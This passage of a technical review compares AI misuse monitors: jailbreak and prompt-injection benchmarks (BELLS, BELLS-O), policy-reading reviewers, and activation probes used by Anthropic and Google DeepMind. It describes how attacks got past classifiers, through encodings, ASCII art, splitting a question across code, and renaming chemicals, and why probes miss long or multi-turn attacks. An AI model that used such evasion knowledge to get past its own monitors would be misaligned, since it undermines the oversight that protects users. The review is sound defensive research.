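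Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence can be useful if it makes attacks require too many resources, even when they remain possible. Learned attackers complicate this argument because they can spread the computation needed for search over many requests. A GCG search against Llama-2 took over an hour per request, which might deter someone with a single harmful goal. Once somebody had trained AmpleGCG and released it, anyone could use it to generate 200 candidate suffixes in four seconds.

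## Benchmarks of trained monitors and case-by-case review

Researchers compare monitors on prompts that people have labeled, because operators usually can't tell whether a monitor's verdict on live traffic was right. Two such benchmarks, published a year apart, support different conclusions about whether specialized classifiers or general-purpose language models make better monitors.

### How a policy change reaches each monitor

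A traditional safety classifier, such as Iris Content Guard, learns its policy during training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read a written policy with each piece of content and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

Suppose a service's policy forbids helping anyone secretly monitor another person, and a user asks how to read their ten-year-old daughter's messages without her knowing. Both monitors flag the request. The service then decides to let parents monitor children under 13.

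To update the classifier, the team has to find the training examples about parents and children and relabel those that the new rule permits. If there are only a few, the team has to write more, including near misses such as a request to monitor a teenager or a spouse. The team then retrains the classifier and checks that it still flags the near misses. To update the reviewer model, the team adds one sentence to the policy, and the change applies from the next request. The team should still test it, because the new sentence might, for example, let through anyone who claims to be a parent.

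Editing the policy helps only if the reviewer applies the edited version. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking content that violated a policy and deleting only the violated rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized monitor that also reads a written policy, did so in only 36%. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and kept flagging them after the rule was deleted.

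Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem. If a monitor judges each item under two policies that require opposite verdicts, it will be right half the time even if it ignores the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image monitors, gives credit only when both verdicts are right, so such a monitor would score zero. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), most benchmarks use a single fixed policy, so they can't detect the problem. For text, *SafePyramid* (2026) supplies the rules with each conversation and asks the monitor to identify every rule the conversation violates.

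### Results for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the internal tool they are based on, and with general models. The first column shows how often a model that was given several policies at once was correct under every policy. The other two columns give F1 scores for flagging violations. All figures are percentages.

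| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies would score only 48% if its errors were independent. The safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they were made from by 11 to 14 points, so training can improve a model's ability to apply an unfamiliar policy. OpenAI trained this ability in Safety Reasoner with reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

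The comparison doesn't include a traditional classifier, but OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. It recommends the reasoning models when a harm is new or changing, labeled examples are scarce, a domain is too nuanced for a small classifier, or a good explanation matters more than speed.

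### BELLS

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) introduced BELLS, a benchmark for products that screen requests to language models. It has 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts. The harmful prompts are split equally among 11 categories: harassment, hacking, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, disinformation, sexual content, privacy, expert advice, government decisions, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

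The benchmark also contains over 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past safeguards. Some change the text, for example by reversing it or encoding it in Base64. Others wrap the request in a story or role-play, and a small number come from PAIR, the attack that repeatedly rewrites a prompt.

Mariaccia and colleagues compared five specialized systems with six frontier models of the time, which they simply asked to output 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. The overall score is

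$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4} D_{\text{direct}} + \tfrac{1}{4} D_{\text{jailbreak}} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - F),$$

where the two $D$ terms are detection rates and $F$ is the false positive rate on benign prompts. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Direct requests detected | Jailbreaks detected | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
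| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (specialized) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard (specialized) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (specialized) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard (specialized) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

The headings of the paper's two detection columns seem to be swapped, since its breakdown by category shows LLM Guard missing almost every direct request. The table above corrects this.

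All six general models scored higher than all five specialized systems, though the gap between Mistral Large and NeMo was too small to tell which was better. NeMo also relies on a general model, since it works by sending GPT-3.5 an elaborate prompt. LLM Guard detected none of the openly harmful requests about hacking or weapons of mass destruction (30 of each). It still scored 0.70, because a system that flags nothing gets 0.5.

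Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse depends on general capability more than specialized training. But LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are designed to detect jailbreaks, so a poor result on direct requests doesn't show that they fail at their own task. Mariaccia and colleagues argue that the test was still appropriate because a real misuse filter has to handle both jailbreaks and direct requests. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage because it supplied the initial labels.

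Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This is a reason to run a separate check, even if the same model does the checking.

### BELLS-O

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) revised this conclusion with a larger benchmark of 33 systems that also measures response time and cost. They ran each specialized system only on the task it was built for. The tests cover harmful requests and responses, 13 jailbreak techniques, and prompt injection. The table lists the top-scoring systems and some others for comparison.

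| Task | System | Detection | False positives | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialized) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Harmful responses | Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialized) | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialized) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 |
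| | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 |
| | PIGuard (specialized) | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (specialized) | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 |
| | PIGuard (specialized) | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 |

On content moderation, which covers the first two tasks, the best specialized and general systems did not differ significantly in detection, and the specialized ones were typically about five times as fast. On jailbreaks, Lakera Guard detected the most but also flagged 82% of the benign prompts, which were harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. That rate would make it unusable for most services. Across the team's own jailbreak set and two others, specialized detectors had a median false positive rate of about 50%, compared with 14% for general models.

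The content moderation result changed mainly because newer classifiers, such as Qwen3Guard, had become available. Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier that both benchmarks tested, still detected only 70% of harmful requests in BELLS-O.

Neither benchmark shows how well a reviewer performs with a detailed policy and time to reason. All the general models in BELLS-O received the same one-line question, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and answered with a single digit. Each answer was a one-pass prediction by a model with very broad training, so the results compare narrow with broad training more than amortized judgment with fresh reasoning. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which counts as a specialized model, detected 89% of harmful requests.

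### Training coverage and other explanations

Waibl and colleagues suggest that specialized classifiers do well when a task has stable categories, as content moderation does, but do poorly when attackers can keep changing the form of a request. Their results by jailbreak technique fit this. PIGuard detected every harmful request written as structured data, such as JSON, but also flagged every benign request written that way. It detected only 6% of harmful requests placed at the end of a list of innocent questions and answers, compared with a median of 92% for general models.

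Retraining gives more direct evidence that coverage matters. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard on unfamiliar prompt injections, some of which stay dormant until a trigger appears. PIGuard detected 47% of the dormant injections and 24% of the others. After further training on similar examples, it detected about 94% of both. The model's size and task had not changed, so missing training data is the most likely cause of the original failures.

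PIGuard's good result in BELLS-O may also depend on test data that resembles its training data. Its developers trained an earlier version, *InjecGuard* (2024), on 20 public datasets with about 61,000 benign samples and 16,000 injections. The two injection datasets in BELLS-O are also public, so they could overlap with those 20.

Other monitors show the same pattern. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that existing monitors did poorly on a benchmark for finding policy violations in records of AI agents' actions, while a four-billion-parameter model trained for the task did well. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from that benchmark's training set to a small monitor's training. The monitor's score on the benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

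Model size explains much less, at least for content moderation. The smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, detected 93% of harmful requests, far more than the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. Ministral 3B also detected 93%, compared with 74% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much more capable model. Size may matter more for jailbreaks, where gpt-oss-120b detected 88% and gpt-oss-20b detected 67%. Part of that difference is because the smaller model often wrote a refusal instead of a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues left those cases out.

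Differences in what counts as a violation matter more. Qwen3Guard has a middle category called "controversial". The 8B version detected 94.9% of harmful requests when that category counted as harmful, but only 82.3% when it didn't. On prompt injection, the general models were asked whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it contained an injection. In one of the two datasets, the injected instructions are often harmless on their own, and GPT-5.2 detected only 37% of them, compared with 85% for PIGuard. In the other, GPT-5.2 detected 96% and PIGuard 99%. The general models might therefore have come much closer to the dedicated detectors if they had been asked about injection.

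Lakera Guard's false positives on jailbreaks have a similar explanation if its developers meant it to flag any attempted jailbreak, harmful or not. But unclear definitions can't explain why PIGuard improved so much after retraining on the same task. Training coverage seems to best explain the specialized detectors' results, while the wording of the question probably explains much of the general models' weakness on prompt injection.

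### Why newer models mostly reduced false alarms

Waibl and colleagues compared how well six pairs of related general models detect jailbreaks. The newer or larger model in each pair usually flagged fewer benign prompts without detecting many more harmful ones. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Comparison | Change in detection | Change in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 vs. GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
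| Claude Sonnet 4.6 vs. 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
| Ministral 14B vs. 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini vs. GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 vs. Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b vs. gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

A new model can differ in how well it separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and also in how suspicious a prompt must look before the model flags it. A standard measure from signal detection theory isolates the first of these:

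$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{detection rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false positive rate}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Under this model, raising the threshold lowers both rates but leaves $d'$ unchanged.

Between Ministral 3B and 14B, $d'$ rises from about 1.2 to 1.8. The larger model separates the prompts better, but it also has a higher threshold, so it improves only by reducing false alarms. GPT-5.2 has a $d'$ of about 2.3 and GPT-5.4 about 2.2, so the newer model seems to have a higher threshold but no better separation. These are rough estimates because the two rates are averages over slightly different sets of data.

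The benchmark doesn't show why the thresholds rose. Developers may have trained newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, which could also make them less likely to call a request harmful. An operator can't directly lower the threshold of a model that returns only a 0 or a 1, but can choose the threshold for a classifier that returns a score.

A lower threshold would not fix every miss. When jailbreaks spelled out the request in ASCII art (large letters made of keyboard characters), general models detected a median of 10% of them. LLM Guard flagged all of these prompts, but also all of the benign ones in the same format. Neither the general models nor LLM Guard could tell harmful ASCII art from harmless.

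### Errors of reviewer models

More reasoning can't make up for information a reviewer doesn't have. gpt-oss-safeguard receives only a policy and the content to classify. In the earlier example, it can't check whether the user is really a parent, and it can't detect that the same user asked about monitoring a girlfriend last week unless the operator includes that conversation. A trained classifier with the same input has the same problem.

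Verdicts can also depend on small choices in how the operator words the question. Waibl and colleagues tried three ways of asking whether a request was harmful. A longer question raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 93.9% to 86.1%. Adding the benchmark's harm categories to the longer question raised GPT-5.2's accuracy only to 89.8%. The best wording for one model may therefore work poorly for its replacement.

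Most models gave nearly the same results when Waibl and colleagues repeated the content-moderation tests. But gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 requests in each of five identical runs. GPT-5.2's detection rate also fell by 4.3 points between runs about six months apart, although its version name had not changed. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

At the prices in BELLS-O, checking a million model responses would cost \$950 with GPT-5.2 and \$107 with gpt-oss-120b, another general model. Qwen3Guard would cost \$86, or \$11 if the operator processed the responses in large batches. These prices are for short texts and almost no reasoning, so a reviewer that works through a long policy would cost more. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

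A reviewer's training can also leave it worse at detecting some kinds of harm than others. GPT-5.2 detected 90% of harmful requests overall but only 67% of those about self-harm and 64% of hate speech. Specialized systems can have even larger gaps. In a single run, Microsoft's content-safety tool detected 90% of hate speech but only 7% of requests about hacking. Overall detection rates don't reveal these gaps, though an operator can estimate them for known categories.

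A reviewer's familiarity with the test prompts can also make it look better than it is. Ministral 3B scored about 97% in an early version of BELLS-O, in which another Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After the researchers paraphrased those prompts, its score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores barely changed.

Written reasoning makes some errors easier to find, but it isn't a reliable record of how the reviewer applied the policy. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain made-up content, including statements that don't match its policy. A hostile user might also put instructions to the reviewer inside the content under review. In a test where user messages tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for gpt-oss-20b. That test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how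 often such an attack would change a verdict.

### Limits of a fixed benchmark

BELLS-O uses fixed prompts. Waibl and colleagues left out attacks optimized by search against a particular model, attacks spread over several messages, and attacks on AI agents. A real attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until the monitor misses it, and Nasr and colleagues used adaptive searches to defeat most of the defences they tested. A determined attacker may therefore succeed more than 5% of the time against a monitor that detects 95% of fixed prompts.

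All the base requests in BELLS-O are also clearly harmful or clearly benign. This excludes borderline requests, such as the one about a daughter's messages, where the wording of a policy matters most. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline requests to raise false positive rates for both types of monitor.

The size of a benchmark can also be misleading. One of the jailbreak sets has 8,233 harmful prompts, but all of them are variations on ten requests. The researchers estimate that, because the variations overlap, the set provides about as much information as 155 independent prompts. For content moderation, a monitor that flags none of the 300 benign requests could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 13,000 false alarms daily.

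New attacks are the hardest to test for. A developer can leave whole attack techniques out of a monitor's training and then test the monitor on them, which gives some idea of how it will handle future attacks. Outside testers usually can't do this with a commercial product, because they don't know which techniques its training data included.

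## Reports from monitors in deployment

Developers who monitor their own models can see real traffic, the model's activations and the monitor's training data, which outside testers can't. Several have described their monitors since 2025. Most screen everything with a trained monitor that needs little compute, then pass suspicious cases to one that needs more.

The low-compute monitor is usually a linear probe. The model already computes its activations to answer, and the probe only multiplies each number in them by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers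 via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

When a probe comes first and only passes the requests it flags to a reviewer, developers can also set a low threshold to catch more of the harmful requests. Each false alarm then uses some extra computation, whereas it would deny a user an answer if the probe blocked requests itself.

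Some systems have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that starts with probes, then uses a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's probes inspect the model's activity at every token it samples.

Live probes also need software that tracks each conversation's position in the batch, because a server processes tokens from many conversations in one pass and the positions change at every step. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents such a system. Operators can run a probe inline, where it can stop a reply, or asynchronously, where it only observes. They must also decide what happens if an inline probe takes too long. Letting the reply continue keeps the service running but leaves that conversation unchecked.

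### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on a written list of harmful and permitted content. Cunningham and colleagues report that this version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Testers later found two ways around Anthropic's separate prompt and reply classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of code and ask the model to reassemble it, which got past the prompt classifier. An attacker could also have the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that the reply looked harmless to a classifier that checked it without the prompt. Anthropic therefore switched to an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with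 the prompt. It was harder to evade but used about 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced.

To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. Only about 10% of traffic then reached the larger classifier, but the smaller one still used 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that compute. In the final system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reviews what the probe escalates. The final score is a weighted average of their scores. Because the reviewer is also a trained classifier, the system combines two amortized methods.

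| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence on compute use is much stronger than the evidence on vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. If both systems were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The difference between the final system and the two-classifier cascade could easily be chance. Experts outside the main red-teaming programme found broadly effective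 jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Training the probe required a change to the usual loss. The labels apply to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token $t$ by

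$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and $\tau$ is 1. A token with a score of −4 then gets about a four-hundredth of the weight of a token with a score of 2. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is heavily penalized.

### Gemini probes and long inputs

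Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and consisted mainly of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

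A made-up example reproduces the linear probe's failure. Suppose a probe gives a score of 6 to each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every other token. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is 2.5, which is clearly suspicious. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.9996, almost the same as the −1 average for a prompt with no harmful request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but causes false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt triggers an alarm 0.01% of the time at 100 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

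The first of four remedies was a better way to combine the scores. The probe the researchers chose computes a weighted average of the scores in each 10-token window, then uses the highest average. This makes one stray token less likely to trigger an alarm, and a long prompt no longer hides a short attack.

The second was an automated search for better designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. It tried about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. In both designs the researchers selected, the search had independently arrived at something close to taking the highest score.

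Third, the researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This helped only a little, and the choice of design mattered far more.

The fourth was to combine the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the cases where its score is very high or very low, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainties were large. Flash was wrong on some cases that the probe got right, so sending it more cases eventually increased the error.

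The table gives error rates in percent. Rewritten attacks are harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories or scenarios.

| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Chosen probe, best 10-token window | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
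| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 27.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The trained probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The smallest language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55% of the long attacks, so processing each prompt afresh doesn't guarantee good results on long inputs either.

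The chosen probe still missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did, and about twice as many rewritten ones. The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones, which may explain part of the difference. Despite these misses, the probe's overall error was only 2.6%, because the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of misses.

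Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code, and real attackers may use long inputs differently.

### A probe for cyber misuse

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on long sessions from the start. The probe reads the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, and has a small memory that it updates at every token. Its training data was about a million labeled chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation within a session.

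The probe was compared with language models that read the same sessions as text. Each method's threshold was meant to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, one of the three text monitors.

| Test | Probe: harmful detected | Probe: harmless flagged | Kimi K3: harmful detected | Kimi K3: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks within sessions | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
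| Whole sessions | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Isolated requests | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |

The probe's main advantage is in locating harm within a session. The two methods are nearly tied at this setting when the task is only to detect whether a session contains any harm. On isolated requests, all three text monitors did better than the probe when the comparison was limited to false positive rates below 10%.

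The comparison may favour the probe because the same procedure labelled the training and test data. In that procedure, a language model worked through a fixed set of policy questions over several calls per chunk, while each text monitor had one call. The probe therefore amortizes a more compute-intensive reviewer than the monitors it beat, and part of its lead may come from learning that reviewer's labelling patterns. When the researchers examined chunks that the probe had flagged but the procedure had labelled harmless, many seemed to be harmful.

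The probe slows the service slightly. When Beam ran on four GPUs and served 64 users at once, sharing one of those GPUs with the probe reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20%.

The probe's results also depended on the source of the data. At a stricter threshold, it detected 92% of harmful sessions from the team's synthetic attacks but only 73% of those from deployment. It also flagged harmless deployment sessions more often. A developer who tested only on synthetic sessions would have overestimated the monitor's performance.

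### How misses pass through two stages

The effect of such a drop depends on where it happens. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The probe catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Of the requests it receives, the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The right-hand column shows what happens if attackers change their methods and the probe catches only 50% of the harmful requests.

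| | Probe catches 90% | Probe catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests sent to the reviewer | 900 | 500 |
| Harmless requests sent to the reviewer | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total the reviewer reads | 20,880 | 20,480 |
| Harmful requests the system catches | 855 | 475 |
| Harmless requests wrongly confirmed | 999 | 999 |
| Harmful requests nobody reviews | 100 | 500 |

The arrangement works well in the first case because the reviewer reads about 2% of the traffic and the system still catches 85.5% of the harmful requests. If the reviewer read everything with the same error rates, it would catch 950 harmful requests but wrongly confirm 49,950 harmless ones as harmful.

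If $r_1$ is the share of harmful requests that the probe catches and $r_2$ is the share of those that the reviewer confirms, the whole system catches

$$r_1 r_2 \leq r_1.$$

If the probe catches 50% of 1,000 harmful requests, the other 500 pass without review, so even a perfect reviewer can't raise the total above 50%. Replacing the 95% reviewer with a perfect one would catch 25 more requests. The Gemini cascade has the same limit for attacks that its probe scores as clearly harmless.

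The operator may not notice the change, because the reviewer's workload falls by only 2%. The number of confirmed attacks falls by more, but that would also happen if fewer people were attacking. If the probe still caught 90% and harmful requests had dropped from 1,000 to about 556, the reviewer would also receive 500 harmful requests, and everything the operator sees would be the same.

### What live figures leave out

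Company reports have the same limitation. Anthropic ran its final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000 and the system flagged about 500. These figures show that the system uses little compute and seldom interrupts users, which a benchmark can't establish for a particular service.

These figures don't show how many of the 500 were harmful, or how many harmful exchanges were among the 945,000 that the probe let through. Anthropic's evidence about misses comes from red-teaming instead, and its red-teamers may not attack the way real users do. Companies also choose which results to publish, and outsiders usually can't check them against the traffic.

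Incidents in deployment can prove that tests miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had not captured, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Such reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

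### Random and targeted audits

An operator can estimate the number of misses by reviewing a random sample of the requests that the probe didn't flag, but the sample has to be very large because misses are rare. In the first case above, 100 of the 979,120 unflagged requests are harmful, so a random audit finds about one miss per 9,800 requests reviewed. After the probe's detection rate falls to 50%, the audit finds about one per 2,000.

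An audit of 1,000 cases would find nothing 90% of the time before the change and 60% of the time after it, so an empty result is weak evidence of whether the change has happened. With 20,000 cases, the operator could expect about 2 misses before the change and 10 after, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But the larger audit nearly doubles the number of cases the reviewer reads. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed even 0.1% of ordinary requests, the audit would produce 20 false alarms, which people would have to separate from the 2 real misses.

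Targeted audits can find more misses for the same effort. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety evaluations. If 80 of the 100 misses were among the 5% of unflagged requests with the highest probe scores, an audit of 10,000 of those requests would find about 16 misses, compared with one in a random sample of the same size.

However, choosing what to audit by the probe's own score fails when the probe is confidently wrong. In the earlier example with 900,000 tokens, the harmful prompt scored almost the same as harmless code, so a targeted audit would probably have missed it. Operators therefore also need some random sampling. OpenAI says the checks on its own monitoring include audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming.

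### Retraining on known misses

Retraining can greatly reduce a kind of miss once an operator knows about it. Adding long prompts to the Gemini attention probe's training reduced its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%, much as retraining had repaired the prompt-injection detector PIGuard. But multi-turn misses fell only from 36% to 29%, so fixing one kind of miss did little for another. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving as they added labeled chunks, up to about a million, and that examples from deployment and outside vendors helped it on cases unlike their synthetic attacks.

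Retraining depends on finding the misses. If a developer collects new examples only from requests that the probe escalated, the training data will leave out the attacks that the probe misses. A random audit that finds 2 misses in 20,000 cases avoids this bias but supplies very few examples. The developer would probably have to write variations on them and test the new monitor on attacks unlike those variations.

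Fixing some failures requires a different input rather than more data. Anthropic's exchange classifier was the earlier prompt classifier with access to the reply and no special training for its new role. Seeing the reply made many disguised requests easier to recognize.

### Disagreement between monitors

Two monitors can reveal each other's misses if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Scores from a probe and a text classifier were less correlated than scores from two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also blocked more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for averaging using the test data, which could exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did nearly as well.

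Disagreement can also provide an estimate of how many attacks both monitors missed. Suppose the probe catches 900 harmful requests, a second monitor catches 800, and 720 are on both lists. If their errors are independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{900 \times 800}{720} = 1{,}000.$$

If the probe then catches only 500 requests and the overlap falls to 400, the estimate is still 1,000, so the probe is now missing half of the harmful requests. People would have to confirm that the requests on both lists were harmful.

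In an ordinary cascade, the second monitor checks only the requests that the probe flagged. The operator can therefore find requests that the probe flagged and the second monitor didn't, but not requests that only the second monitor would have flagged. Running the second monitor on a random sample of all traffic would fix this with moderate extra compute, though the sample would need to be large enough to contain some attacks.

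The estimate is too low if the monitors share a weakness. In the first example, if the overlap were 780 instead of 720, the formula would give a total of about 923, and the operator would estimate that the probe missed about 23 requests when it actually missed 100. Monitors trained on the same synthetic data, or on labels from the same language model, may well share weaknesses.
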